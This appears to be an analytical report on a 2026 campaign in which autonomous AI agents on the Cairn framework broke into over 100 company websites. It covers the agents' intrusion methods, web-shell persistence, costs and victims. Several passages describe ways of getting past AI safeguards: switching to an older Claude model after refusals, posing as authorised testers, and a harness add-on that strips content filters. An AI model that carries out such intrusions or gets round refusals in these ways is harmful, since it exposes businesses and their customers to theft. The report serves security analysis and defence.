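The mix of weaknesses is poor evidence of which flaws are most common in online shops, because the operator had told the agents which tactics to prefer, and the need to end with a web shell favoured flaws that let a visitor put a program on the server. Fadda also credits the agents with "a pinch of luck".

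### The large company

Fagerland told Reuters that some of the agents' techniques had impressed him. Claims Journal gives one example, an attack on a big company it does not name.

The agents began with the company's main public application and found no weakness in it. They then searched digital records, many of which are public, for other systems connected with the company. A large company may have hundreds of web addresses, some left over from projects its staff have forgotten.

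Among these systems, the agents found a control panel that anyone on the internet could reach. It belonged to the company and was unrelated to Cairn's panel. The company's panel had a subtle weakness in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, the agents reported that they had used this weakness to make the server run their commands.

The agents needed the list of a company's systems to find its control panel, and the control panel to find the weakness. Cairn's shared record kept each finding available for the next step. None of the earlier findings was a break-in on its own, since a list of systems is harmless and many companies leave a control panel open to the internet without anyone getting in.

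Human intruders and penetration testers also look for forgotten systems when the main site is secure. But a person has to decide whether to spend more time on a weak lead, and usually has easier targets. The operator behind AIA0001 didn't have to choose, because some agents could pursue the lead while others worked on different sites.

### What a day of attempts looks like

A separate Cairn campaign against universities in East Asia, which began on 8 September 2026, gives a better idea of how agents spend so many hours. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) summarises Amazon's research on it.

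At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a data server that required no password. They tried several ways of using this access to take control of the machine, but all failed. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, research papers and similar sources, and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, also without success.

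Finally, the agents found a zero-day flaw, one the developers did not yet know about, in the upload feature of an open-source program for analysing medical images. They went from studying how the program worked to placing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

For more than 22 hours of this attack, the agents gained no access. An operator who stopped them after 20 hours would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the university was well defended.

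### The 23-hour average

Radar Digital reports that successful projects in the AIA0001 campaign took slightly under 23 hours on average. At that rate, a hundred successes represent about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. An expert might have needed far less time on some of the sites, so this total is a better measure of the agents' persistence than of the labour they replaced.

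The times probably varied widely around the average. Fadda writes that the agents worked for hours and sometimes for days, and Unit 42 found a similar range in its own case. So a company could not count on having most of a day to notice an attack.

If the failed projects ran for as long as the successful ones, the operator must have had about fifty projects running at any moment, or three or four on each panel. That is a modest load for rented servers, because the companies that run the models do the heavy computing.

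*AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026) misleadingly compares the 23 hours with the time companies take to install security updates, which is usually longer. The time to install an update is counted from when the software's maker releases it, whereas the 23 hours started when the agents first looked at the site. By then the flaw may have been there for years, and if it was in code that the shop had written for itself, there was no update to install. Cross also points out, more convincingly, that small shops rarely have tools that would alert them to an intruder within a day.

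### The success rate and what it counts

According to Radar Digital, NorForge estimates the success rate at about 10%, which would mean about 110 successes in 1,100 projects. Reuters' figures give a slightly lower rate of one in twelve, but both rates are rough.

The rate applies to the sites the operator selected and doesn't show that agents like these could get into a tenth of all websites. The operator had chosen mostly working shops with a fair amount of traffic. Such a shop has logins, a database and a checkout, each of which gives an intruder something to test. A plain website with a few fixed pages gives an intruder much less to test.

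Different definitions of success also distort comparisons between groups of attackers. Suppose two operators with equally capable agents attack the same shop, and both compromise it to the same degree by placing a web shell on its server. If the first operator asked for a web shell, Cairn marks the project "goal met". If the second asked for card numbers, the project is still unfinished, and it will count as a failure if the server holds none.

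The attackers in the espionage case gained access to or took data from 10 of at least 19 organisations, according to Mirko Zorz's summary of Unit 42's research. That is about five times the rate for AIA0001, but it doesn't show that the spies had better agents. Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or loss of data. In one of its examples, a registration system that was open to anyone exposed about 500 user records. An AIA0001 project with the same result would not have met its goal, because nobody could have run commands on the server. The spies also prepared at least one attack with information gathered in advance, and they tried some targets more than once.

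### What the failures mean

About 1,000 of the AIA0001 projects did not reach their goal, but some of the shops they targeted may still have had flaws that the agents overlooked or could not exploit in time. The university attack succeeded after a long run of failures, so a second attempt with a stronger model might get into some of the same shops.

A failed project may also have done damage. SQL injection can let an intruder read a shop's customer records without being able to place a program on the server. The operator's definition would count that as a failure, even though the shop had been breached. The count of more than 100 companies may therefore leave out some whose data the agents saw. Working out how many would require the facts recorded in the unsuccessful projects, not just the success rate.

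The 90% figure is weak reassurance for the shops because it shows only that agents with this goal, these models and this much time usually did not get a web shell.

### Access kept for later

The web shells gave the operator lasting access, which Snorre thinks the group wanted. According to Cross, the agents planted web shell uploaders, small programs used mainly to accept further files. An intruder can leave one on a server and add more capable tools later. Small files are also easier to overlook among the thousands in a typical online shop.

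An operator can lose access through a web shell if the company rebuilds its website, moves it to a new server, or finds the file in a security scan. Other criminals who discover the same flaw may also remove the web shell to keep the site for themselves. An operator who collects access faster than they can use it will lose some of it, so they have a reason to return soon or sell it.

Intruders can also keep access without leaving a program behind. Mirko Zorz reports that the attackers in the espionage case guessed a working password at a semiconductor company, then created new administrator accounts and a long-lived access key. A search for hidden files would not have found the accounts or the key. Published reports on AIA0001 emphasise web shells, but a company that removed a web shell would still have had reason to check its list of administrators.

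### Skilled work or ordinary flaws

Fagerland thinks the attack on the large company took skill. "It's not straightforward to come up with solutions like that," he told Reuters, in a story that Claims Journal reprinted. "It's not script kiddie stuff." A script kiddie is a novice who runs other people's attack programs without understanding them.

CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, said that the agents in the university campaign found a flaw the software's own developers had missed, and that no person had told the agents where to look. A program that only tries known flaws could not have found it.

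Unit 42, by contrast, concluded from its own case that autonomous AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity, according to Mirko Zorz. The flaws in that case were familiar ones, including weak passwords, faulty login checks and old vulnerabilities that the victims had never fixed. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found agents using standard tools in the campaigns they tracked. Both work with Unit 42, so their finding adds more cases but is not independent confirmation.

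Unit 42 and Fagerland disagree partly because Unit 42 was classifying the flaws, while Fagerland was describing how the agents found and used one. Even a flaw of a decades-old type can be hard to find, and the agents may need skill to exploit it. The zero-day in the medical program was a common type of mistake that nobody had noticed.

Fagerland's evidence for AIA0001 is weaker than his quotation suggests, because he chose the large-company case for having impressed him, and it is only one of more than a hundred. The weaknesses Fadda names are among the best known in web security, so many of the other break-ins may have been much simpler. Unit 42's conclusion is also limited, since it concerns a different group of attackers and mostly different kinds of target.

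Criminals have long used scripts to attack thousands of websites at once, usually by trying one known flaw on every site. Such a script fails wherever that flaw is missing. Cross points out that before agents, an attacker who wanted to study each site and adapt to it needed a person to make the decisions. The AIA0001 agents made those decisions at more than a thousand sites in three weeks. Even if every flaw they used was ordinary, they adapted their attacks to individual mid-sized shops, which few intruders would previously have thought worth the time.

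Fagerland's remark about script kiddies was about the agents and may not apply to the operator. Someone who writes sixty words and waits for a result needs little understanding of how the break-in works. This operator may well have been an expert, given the automated selection of shops and the 14 panels. But the skill that impressed Fagerland came from the agents, and a novice with the same software could have gotten much of it too.

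## Which AI models did the work

The agents in the October campaign probably ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. Several reports also mention Anthropic's Claude Code, but no published evidence shows that a Claude model was used. The evidence for DeepSeek is also weak, since it consists of names the operator gave the agents.

Who could have stopped the campaign depends partly on which model it used. A company that hosts a model can refuse a customer's requests or close the account. If the company has also published the model for download, it can't block the use of copies that other people run.

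### The names on the panels

According to Reuters, the campaign "appeared to be using a mixture" of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Reuters does not specify the version of either or explain how the hacker combined them.

Two summaries of Fagerland's report are more specific. Fadda quotes the names of two of Cairn's workers. One name, "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash", seems to combine the names of a harness, Claude Code, and a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other is "pi_openrouter_deepseek". "Pi" is probably an open-source coding tool of that name, and OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that lets customers use many companies' models with one account. The second name doesn't show which DeepSeek model the worker used.

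Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, also infers from the names that the Chinese-speaking attacker combined V4.1 Flash with Claude Code. Antipov does not mention OpenRouter. The OpenRouter worker may have belonged to somebody else, because Fadda lists the two names together without assigning them to an operator, and Fagerland had also found other criminals' panels.

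The names were labels on a control page that outsiders were never supposed to see, so the operator probably did not choose them to mislead anyone. A label is more likely to be outdated, but the V4.1 Flash label had little time to become so. *DeepSeek's Cheap Agents Go Local* (2026), from the newsletter Agent Community, reported the model as news on 10 September, and the campaign began on 25 September.

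The names also don't show how much each worker did. If the operator ran several models, nobody outside the operation can say which one found the way into the large company that impressed Fagerland.

Uncertainty about which model attackers used is common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of published cases, listed 289 attacks in mid-November and named a model in 119 of them (41%). The ledger counts a provider's own records and recovered prompts among the strongest evidence that attackers used AI. Fagerland found the operator's instructions on the panels, so the use of AI in this campaign is well established, but those instructions would have looked the same whichever model received them.

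### The difference between Claude Code and Claude

Claude Code normally sends its requests to a Claude model, but it can also use another company's model that accepts requests in the same format.

Email works in a similar way. Someone can use Microsoft's Outlook program to read and send mail from a Gmail account, so a visitor who sees Outlook on the screen can't tell from that which company carries the mail.

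If the worker name is accurate, DeepSeek's model chose how to attack a shop, using tools provided by Anthropic's Claude Code software. The requests went to whoever was running that model, not to Claude, so Claude's trained refusals had no effect on them.

The "mixture" that Reuters describes could mean that the hacker ran DeepSeek inside Claude Code, or that the hacker used DeepSeek for some tasks and a Claude model for others. The worker name fits the first reading, and nothing published so far supports the second. A Claude model could still have run under an unpublished name.

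SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) leaves the same question open about an earlier case, an espionage campaign against governments and financial firms that the security company Hunt.io discovered in June 2026. The attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro to rework attack programs and create phishing pages, which imitate real websites to collect passwords. SC Media describes both as AI tools and does not say whether Claude Code was running a Claude model.

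Criminals have used Claude models in other campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) describes a WIRED article about research by CrowdStrike, a large security company. CrowdStrike examined the servers of four hacking groups active between May and August and found that they had mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. These groups had also left their servers open to the internet. It would therefore not be very surprising if the October campaign used a Claude model, but only evidence from that campaign could show that it did.

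### Kimi and the older Claude model

The published evidence does not show that the October hacker used Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The full Reuters story mentions neither Kimi nor Moonshot, and the worker names that Fadda and Antipov report do not suggest a link to either. Kimi would have been a plausible choice, as would several other cheap models.

The Reuters story doesn't mention an older Claude model either. That finding comes from Sela's report on the September campaign, in which the operator ran three harnesses on four models:

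| Harness | Job in the September campaign | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Directing the campaign and attacking some targets itself | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Strix | Scanning websites for weaknesses | GLM 5.2, later DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Cairn | Breaking in | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

Sela reports that the operator used Opus 4.6 in Hermes after newer models refused the requests. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) lists the same four models, which do not include Kimi.

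The two campaigns are easy to confuse because both operators apparently ran Cairn on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the reports on them came out less than a month apart. Even if one person was behind both, the September finding would not show that Claude was used in the October break-ins. Those break-ins were Cairn projects, and in September Cairn's agents ran on DeepSeek while Opus ran in Hermes.

The evidence on models is also much better for September. Gambit had logs of the agents' calls to the models and a copy of the OpenRouter account balance. For October, Fagerland had only the names on the panels.

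### Why an operator might mix models

Price is the most obvious reason to choose V4.1 Flash. According to Agent Community, it scores 98% as high as Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, at 1.4% of the cost. If the same ratio held for break-ins, the $5,000 campaign would have cost about $360,000 on Astra. Few criminals would spend that much to attack a thousand shops when most of the attempts would fail.

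V4.1 Flash has other advantages for long, unattended runs. Agent Community puts its speed at 300 to 500 tokens, roughly a page of text, per second. This shortens the wait at every step, and the time saved adds up because some projects ran for more than five days, as Antipov reports. The model can also take in a million tokens at once, about 2,500 pages.

Agent Community's *Cheap Models, Standardized Agents* (2026) reported in August that the previous version, V4 Flash, was beating V4 Pro on three tests at about a third of the price. One of them was CyberGym, which measures how well AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software. Yet the attackers in Unit 42's espionage case apparently switched from V4 Flash to V4 Pro when Flash had failed against a target. They may have found Pro better at real break-ins, or they may just have wanted to try a second model, since two models of similar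 ability make different guesses and one may try something the other missed.

When the newer models refused in September, the operator switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes, about seven or eight per session. The operator could instead have moved all the work in Hermes to DeepSeek, which was already running in Cairn. Sela does not give a reason for the choice. Opus 4.6 may have been better at work that a person was closely directing, or the operator may have been used to Claude.

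A refusal is more of a problem when nobody is watching. Someone typing into Hermes sees it at once and can try another model, but a Cairn worker that is refused has no result to report, and every other worker on that model may be refused too. An operator running fifty projects would therefore value a model that rarely refuses, even if it were somewhat less capable.

OpenRouter customers can easily switch between models from many companies because they use one account and one balance for all of them. The September operator reached all four models through OpenRouter. If the second worker name belongs to AIA0001, the October operator also used OpenRouter for at least some of the work.

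None of this shows why the October operator chose DeepSeek. Its low price alone would be reason enough, and an operator satisfied with it may never have needed another model.

### What a provider can do about a hosted model

A hosted model runs on a company's computers. Users send each request there and get the answer back, so the company can intervene before, during or after the request.

An AI company can train its model to refuse criminal work and add filters that block a request before the model answers. In the September campaign, newer Claude models refused the operator's requests, but the operator could still use the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have added stricter filters to Opus 4.6 or withdrawn it. Withdrawing a model also affects honest customers, who may have built and tested software around it.

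AI models' refusals are unreliable against people who lie about having permission. Bot Mutiny reports that all four of CrowdStrike's groups got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests.

The company running a model can compare requests over days or weeks, so its monitoring can catch misuse that the model would miss, since the model usually has only the current request. A request to test one Canadian shop for weaknesses could come from a tester the shop had hired. That explanation becomes very hard to believe if the same account sends requests about sixty unrelated shops in one day and about sixty more the next. The pattern would be less obvious if each of the 14 panels used a separate account, because each account would then have attacked only about four new shops a day.

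A provider that recognises the pattern can ban the account and keep records that may later help the police or the victims. A ban is most effective when few companies offer the model. Someone banned from Claude, for example, has to find another way to get access or settle for a different company's model.

A gateway passes requests from many customers to the model's provider, so the provider may see the content of a request without knowing who sent it. The company running the gateway knows which account sent the request and how the customer paid, so it may be better able to stop that customer.

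### What changes when anyone can download the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its answers. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. DeepSeek has published the weights of V4.1 Flash, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

DeepSeek cannot see what people ask such a copy or cut off their access to it. Any refusals that the company trained into the model remain at first, but anyone who has the weights can weaken them with further training. If DeepSeek released a more cautious version, the old copies would keep working.

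The October hacker may not have run the model at home. Agent Community puts V4.1 Flash at 552 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, plus 196 billion in a separate memory. At one byte each, they would fill about 750 gigabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary computer. Paying a company that already had the model running would have been much simpler, and the worker name containing "openrouter" suggests that at least one operator did so.

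In that case someone could still have monitored the requests and closed the account. But because the weights are public, several companies can sell access to the same model, each with its own rules. An operator banned by one company can switch to another and keep using the model. Bans would delay a campaign like this one, but would stop it only if most hosting companies looked for the same behaviour and acted on it.

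Safeguards in the harness offer even less protection. The September operator had given Hermes an add-on meant to remove its content filters. Hermes is open-source and ran on the operator's server, so its developers could not prevent the change. Cairn's ban on unauthorised use likewise depends on users choosing to obey it.

### What the providers have said

The Reuters story contains no comment on the October campaign from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot or OpenRouter, and it doesn't say whether Satter asked them for one. Le1xia0, who wrote Cairn, is the only software developer the story quotes.

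The companies that host the models could probably settle much of the question from their own records. The agents had to include the web address of the site they were attacking in their requests to the model. If Anthropic still has its records from 25 September onwards, and a search for a few dozen of the victims' addresses found nothing, that would be strong evidence that the agents didn't use a Claude model. A company that hosted DeepSeek for the operator would find many matches, and could see how many tokens the operator used.

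DeepSeek might find no record of the break-ins even if the operator used only its model, because the operator could have bought access from another host. Most of the victims' names are not public, so an AI company that wanted to search its records would first need the list from Reuters or NorForge.

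## What each intrusion cost

The $50 figure is Fagerland's estimate, made without seeing any bills. It covers only what the operator paid to run the models, with the cost of all the failed attempts spread across the successful ones.

### How NorForge reached $50

NorForge estimated that a project cost about $5 on average, including those that failed or stopped early, and that about 10% succeeded, according to Radar Digital. An operator who gets into one shop in ten pays for ten projects per success:

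$5 ÷ 0.10 = $50

Fagerland's total of roughly $5,000 for the campaign is consistent with a cost of $5 per project, given how round the numbers are. At that rate, 1,100 projects would cost $5,500, which is again $50 for each of the 110 successes. Reuters' figures of 1,200 sites and just over 100 breaches give a total of $6,000, or nearly $60 per breach. But the match is weak confirmation, because Fagerland's total probably came from the same guess about the cost of one project.

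NorForge acknowledged considerable uncertainty because it had no access to the agents' token use. Radar Digital does not explain where the $5 came from. Fagerland could have estimated the tokens from the steps recorded on the panels and multiplied them by DeepSeek's prices. The result would then also depend on whether the model was the one given in the worker names.

Dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes is a sensible way to measure what each intrusion cost in a campaign like this. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends this measure for testing AI models and calls it the expected cost per success. Irregular is a security lab that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Goldman, 2026, *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business*). In one of Irregular's tests, a model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. The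 average run cost $40.18 and 4.16% of runs succeeded, so each success cost $965. The successful runs cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stopped once it reached the goal, while many failed runs continued to the limit.

The AIA0001 operator may have spent $5 or less on the project that broke into a particular shop, and the other $45 on failures elsewhere.

But Irregular ran the same challenge many times, while the operator mostly tried different shops. So $50 is the average price of getting into some shop on the list, and it wouldn't necessarily buy access to one chosen in advance. Ten attempts on a shop with no flaw the agents can exploit would cost $50 and all fail.

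### Comparing the campaigns

Researchers who studied two similar campaigns had better evidence of cost, because they found records of what the operators had spent.

In the September campaign, the operator reviewed the costs of 101 completed scans, which averaged $25.46 and ranged from $3.13 to $79.31 depending on the target. Readers could easily mistake the "$25 a Company" in the title of Sela's report for the price of a break-in. Constantin's headline, "$25 a scan", is more accurate because the operator paid for each scan whether or not it led to a break-in.

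The other campaign took place in November. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes how agents broke into three companies that handle card payments for online shops. Faisal's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (2026) reports that the operator paid $75.77 for 24 runs, or just over $3 each.

The right comparison for the $25 and the $3 is therefore NorForge's $5 per project. On that basis, the September operator paid about five times as much per attempt. Comparing the $25 with the $50 would wrongly suggest that the operator paid half as much.

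Even the costs per attempt don't cover quite the same work. NorForge's $5 covers a complete attempt with Cairn. The November figure covers only Strix, which searched for weaknesses, and the September scans were probably Strix runs too. In both campaigns, breaking in with Cairn would have cost extra.

Much of the difference between $25 and $3 probably comes from the models, because Strix used the cheaper V4.1 Flash only in November, for the 24 runs with a known cost. Strix's November runs used 7.44 billion tokens, or about 266 million each, at roughly one cent per million. They included nearly 125,000 messages, or about 60,000 tokens per message. Most of these tokens were probably from the earlier record of the run, which the model rereads at every turn, and many providers charge much less for text the model has recently processed.

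The costs per breach can also be compared, but only roughly. Sela found that the September operator had spent $7,005.71 in the four weeks to 25 August, and put the total three weeks later at between $12,000 and $18,000. The operator therefore spent about $240 to $520 a day in those last three weeks, or between $1,400 and $3,100 over the six days from 10 to 15 September. The agents compromised at least 27 companies in those six days, at roughly $53 to $116 each. The cost per company may have been higher if some of the break-ins relied on scans the operator had paid for in August.

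Bureau of AI's *Hackers used Strix and Cairn AI tools to breach payment providers* (2026) reports that in November the attackers paid OpenRouter $230.03 and compromised eight organisations, which is about $29 per organisation. The total may leave out the cost of the last four Strix runs, which used a different service.

| Campaign | Cost per attempt | Rough cost per breach |
|---|---|---|
| September (Sela) | $25.46 per completed scan | $53 to $116 |
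| AIA0001 (Radar Digital) | About $5 per project | About $50 |
| November (Faisal; Bureau of AI) | About $3 per scan | About $29 |

The investigators counted different things as a breach, so the table can't show which operator was most efficient. But the other two campaigns make a figure of $50 believable.

The November bill is the best outside check on NorForge's $5, because AIA0001 apparently used the same model. It also suggests that $5 could be too low. The Strix scans that Sela timed in August averaged just over four hours, while successful AIA0001 projects took nearly 23. But more hours don't always mean more tokens, because harnesses may differ in how many agents they run at once.

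### How far off the estimate could be

The cost per breach depends on the cost of a project and the share of projects that succeed. The table shows the cost per breach for project costs of $5 (NorForge) and $3 and $25 (the other campaigns).

| Cost per project | 5% succeed | 10% succeed | 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $60 | $30 | $15 |
| $5 | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| $25 | $500 | $250 | $125 |

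The success rate is the more certain of the two, since the panels recorded how each project ended. If one in five of the reported successes was false, a real breach would have cost $62.50 instead of $50. The rate would fall to 5% only if half of the reported successes were false.

The estimated cost per project could be wrong by much more. At $25 each, the 1,100 projects would have cost $27,500. But an operator using stolen accounts would have paid little or nothing for the tokens.

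An operator can also spend more on each attempt to improve the chance of success. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its cyber tests that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Doubling the spending lowers the cost per breach only if the success rate more than doubles. If the operator spent $10 per project instead of $5, and the success rate rose from 10% to 15%, the agents would get into more shops, but the cost per breach would rise from $50 to about $67.

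An operator with a long list of shops would therefore often do better to spend little on each and move on. This operator let some projects run for more than five days, perhaps because nobody was watching the cost closely.

### Costs the estimate leaves out

The $50 covers only model use. *Beyond Success Rate*, a paper on evaluating security agents, counts tool spending separately from model spending. A real attack also has other costs.

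The AIA0001 operator also needed servers, traffic estimates and the software that tested the checkouts. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the operator of the November campaign used two rented servers and 3,537 proxies, machines that relay traffic to hide where it comes from. That operator also screened 188 merchants' websites to find out which payment companies received full card details.

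For AIA0001, these preparations probably added only modestly to the cost of each breach, because the operator could spread the expense over more than 100 breaches. If the operator spent $500 on servers and data and worked for 40 hours, valued at $50 an hour, the preparations would add $2,500, or about $25 per breach. If the same person then attacked another thousand shops, much of the preparation would already be done.

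However, much of the work of making money from the access, such as installing a skimmer, has to be repeated for each shop. Two hours per shop at the same $50 an hour would cost $100, twice as much as the model use. The operator can skip shops that look worthless, but has to check each one first.

### When an attack pays

An attack is worth making if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, exceeds the cost of the attempt. In symbols, with *p* for the chance of success, *V* for the average value of a success and *c* for the cost of an attempt:

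*p* × *V* > *c*, or *V* > *c* ÷ *p*

With NorForge's numbers, *V* has to be more than $50. *V* should be counted after subtracting the cost of turning the access into money, so if that work costs $100 per shop, a successful break-in has to bring in more than $150.

Whether the operator of the AIA0001 break-ins made a profit is unknown, because NorForge's estimate covers only spending and nobody has published any figures for income. Cross writes that the campaign was profitable "by a margin the attacker's cost sheet makes clear", but no cost sheet for it is public.

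The amount an attacker would need to earn is easier to judge. If 2% of visits end in a purchase, the smallest shops in the operator's range might take about 4,000 orders a month. If a skimmer copied a card from each order for one month, the operator would recover the $50 by selling the cards for 1.25 cents each. If only one web shell in ten led to a working skimmer, the price would have to be 12.5 cents. Installing the skimmers and selling the cards would add to the cost, and cards are harder to copy at shops that send customers to an outside company's page to pay. Still, shops of this size look worth attacking under a wide range of assumptions.

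### Whether small shops are now worth attacking

According to Cross, NorForge claims that cheap agents make smaller online businesses financially viable targets for the first time. The campaign is weak evidence for this, because the operator's standard criteria excluded very small shops.

At a shop with 50 orders a month, a month of skimming would have to bring in $1 per card to cover the $50 break-in, or $10 per card if only one web shell in ten led to a working skimmer. Installing the skimmer takes about as much work as it would at a shop with 4,000 orders. At $100 for that work, the criminal would need another $2 per card. A cheap break-in isn't enough to make a small shop profitable, but the shop might still be profitable if the skimmer stayed in place for a year, or if agents could do the later work as cheaply as they broke in.

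The average value of a successful break-in can also hide large differences between victims. In September, the 600,000 card records that Sela counted came from only two companies, although the agents had compromised at least 27. In November, 737,793 cards came from three payment processors. The $230.03 paid to OpenRouter works out to about three cents per hundred of those cards. An attacker can profit overall even if most break-ins earn nothing. If attempts cost the same, targeting payment processors may be far more profitable than targeting small shops, provided the agents can get in.

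Simple scripts had already made small websites cheap to attack, so "for the first time" is also too strong. Agents lower the cost mainly for shops that such a script would miss, where an attacker has to study the site to find a way in.

The amount agents save on that kind of attack depends on what a person would charge to do it. Cross writes that manual break-ins used to involve too much "overhead" to be worthwhile against small shops, but gives no price. At $50 an hour, a human intruder would have to examine about ten shops and get into one of them within an hour to match the agents' cost. That pace seems unrealistic for anything beyond the simplest flaws.

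It would also be useful to compare these costs with the market price of access to similar shops, since an operator can sell a web shell without installing a skimmer. If buyers paid $200 each, 100 sales would bring in $20,000, about four times the estimated spending on models. At $20 each, the same sales would bring in $2,000, which wouldn't cover that spending, let alone the other costs.

Suppose a break-in is worth $1,000 after subtracting the cost of the later work. At $5 per attempt, the attacks would lose money only if fewer than one in 200 succeeded. At a success rate of 10%, they would lose money only if each attempt cost more than $100, twenty times NorForge's estimate. A shop can protect itself by fixing its flaws, but the operator would lose only about $5 on the failed attempt and could move on to the next shop.

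## The companies hit and what was exposed

Reuters named three of the companies whose websites the agents reported entering: Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins. All three described limited incidents, but none is mainly an online shop, so their experience may not reflect what happened at the mid-sized retailers the operator was looking for.

### What the companies said

Deere, the American farm equipment maker, told Reuters that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed." In the remarks Reuters quotes, Deere did not identify the website or explain how it had checked for access. The lack of any indication does not prove that nobody accessed sensitive information. A web server usually logs the pages visitors request, but those logs may not show what an intruder did through a web shell, and an intruder who controls the server may be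 able to delete them.

SharkNinja, which makes vacuum cleaners and kitchen appliances, said it had contained the threat and that the hackers had hit a standalone site with only product support information, according to Claims Journal. This is more reassuring than Deere's statement because it describes what was on the site, and a site with only support information has no customer records to steal. But customers trust support sites, so an intruder who can change the pages could still add a false helpline number or a warranty form that asks for card details.

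Cummins, the engine manufacturer, said it was "investigating the report of a potential cyber-attack" on a website that an outside vendor ran for it. A company in this position may have to ask the vendor for the server's records before it can say anything definite. Vendors often run websites for several clients, sometimes on one server, and a web shell on a shared server could expose the other clients too.

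Two smaller businesses also acknowledged that the hacker had compromised them. The other victims listed in the Cairn data did not return messages. Some may have mistaken an email about a hack for a scam, and lawyers may have advised others to say nothing. A break-in could matter far more to a small shop than to Deere, because the shop's website may be its whole business.

NorForge confirmed one of the claimed intrusions without relying on the victim. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that NorForge's researchers reached an uploader web shell on the website of a hardware parts seller. There may be other confirmed intrusions, since Radar Digital refers to verified "examples" in the plural. The web shell proves that someone had left a way back into the site, but it doesn't show whether anyone had used it.

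### A breached website and a breached company

A large company's public website often runs on a rented server, separate from the network that holds its email, payroll and product designs. An intruder who breaks into the website controls that server but needs a further step to reach the internal network, such as finding a password on the server that also works inside the company. AIA0001 projects usually ended once the agents had placed a web shell, so a status of "goal met" doesn't mean they had reached anything beyond the website.

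The separation offers less protection to an online shop. The shop's software has to look up customers and their orders, so the server normally stores the password to the customer database. An intruder with a web shell can usually read that password and use it to get names, addresses and order histories.

A shop's own records are less likely to include full card numbers, because many shops use an outside payment provider and never store the numbers. So past customers' cards may be safe even after a serious break-in. Future customers are at greater risk, because the intruder could add a skimmer, which is code that copies card details as customers enter them at checkout.

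### What is known about theft

Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took in these break-ins. The best place to look for any stolen data would be the operator's storage, where Sela found the cards stolen in the September campaign.

Similar evidence may have been available in October. Snorre includes a picture of a task on an open Cairn panel that exposed "root access to the attacker's data drop". A data drop is a server where an intruder collects stolen files, and root access is full control of it. The caption does not identify the panel's operator. If it was AIA0001, the server's contents might show what the hacker had taken. But a private researcher who logged in with the exposed password could be breaking the law, so the police would probably have to do the search.

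Claims Journal reports that another hacker Fagerland watched stole a large quantity of credit card data. EconoTimes describes a separate Cairn operation with English-language instructions to steal cryptocurrency and card data. Both findings come from the same investigation, but neither is evidence that the Chinese-speaking hacker, AIA0001, stole anything.

### The spread of targets and the likely aim

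AIA0001 targeted "a wide swath of organizations", mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia, according to Snorre. The operator's typical task also listed Canada, which seems to have had fewer targets. The operator's list may have contained few Canadian shops with the right amount of traffic. Population can't explain the difference, since Canada has more people than Australia.

This is the spread of the sites the agents tried to break into, and the successful break-ins may be spread differently. For example, if many Japanese shops used the same badly written software, Japan could have a larger share of the breaches than of the attempts. The three companies Reuters named are all based in the United States, so their statements don't show how much damage was done in the other three countries.

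The operator concentrated on online shops and payment systems. The targets also included makers of tractors and diesel engines. Manufacturers often sell spare parts and branded goods online, so an automated test for a working checkout would pick up their sites as well as those of clothing retailers.

NorForge believes the operator wanted lasting access to profit from it later, but EconoTimes points out that this is the firm's own assessment. In the instructions, the operator asked for a way into the shops but did not say what would happen next.

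The operator insisted on a working checkout, which supports NorForge's view, because a criminal who wanted a server for sending spam or hosting fake login pages could use almost any website. An operator who planned to sell the web shells to card thieves would also want a working checkout. In either case, customers could have their card details stolen weeks or months after the break-in.

### The passwords and keys on the panels

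The operator's carelessness exposed the victims a second time, because the agents recorded passwords and API keys, as they worked, on panels that anyone could read. An API key is a string of characters that one program uses, much like a password, to identify itself to another. A shop's website might use one key to send order confirmations through an email company and another to request refunds from its payment provider.

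NorForge's researchers found hundreds of these secrets, and an automated tool classed 11% of them as valid, according to Radar Digital. If "hundreds" means 200 to 999, then probably about 20 to 110 of the secrets worked. Some may have been unrelated to AIA0001's victims, because the researchers had also looked at other operators' panels, and the task that exposed the data drop shows that attackers had left some of their own passwords visible.

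Some of the other 89% may also have worked, because the tool may have been unable to test them. A tool of this kind typically tests a key by presenting it to the service that issued it. This works for well-known cloud and email companies, but the tool may have no way to test the password to a shop's own database. Even a valid key, however, can be almost useless to a thief. Payment companies, for instance, issue some keys that shops are meant to place openly in their web pages, and an agent collecting everything that resembles a key might record those too.

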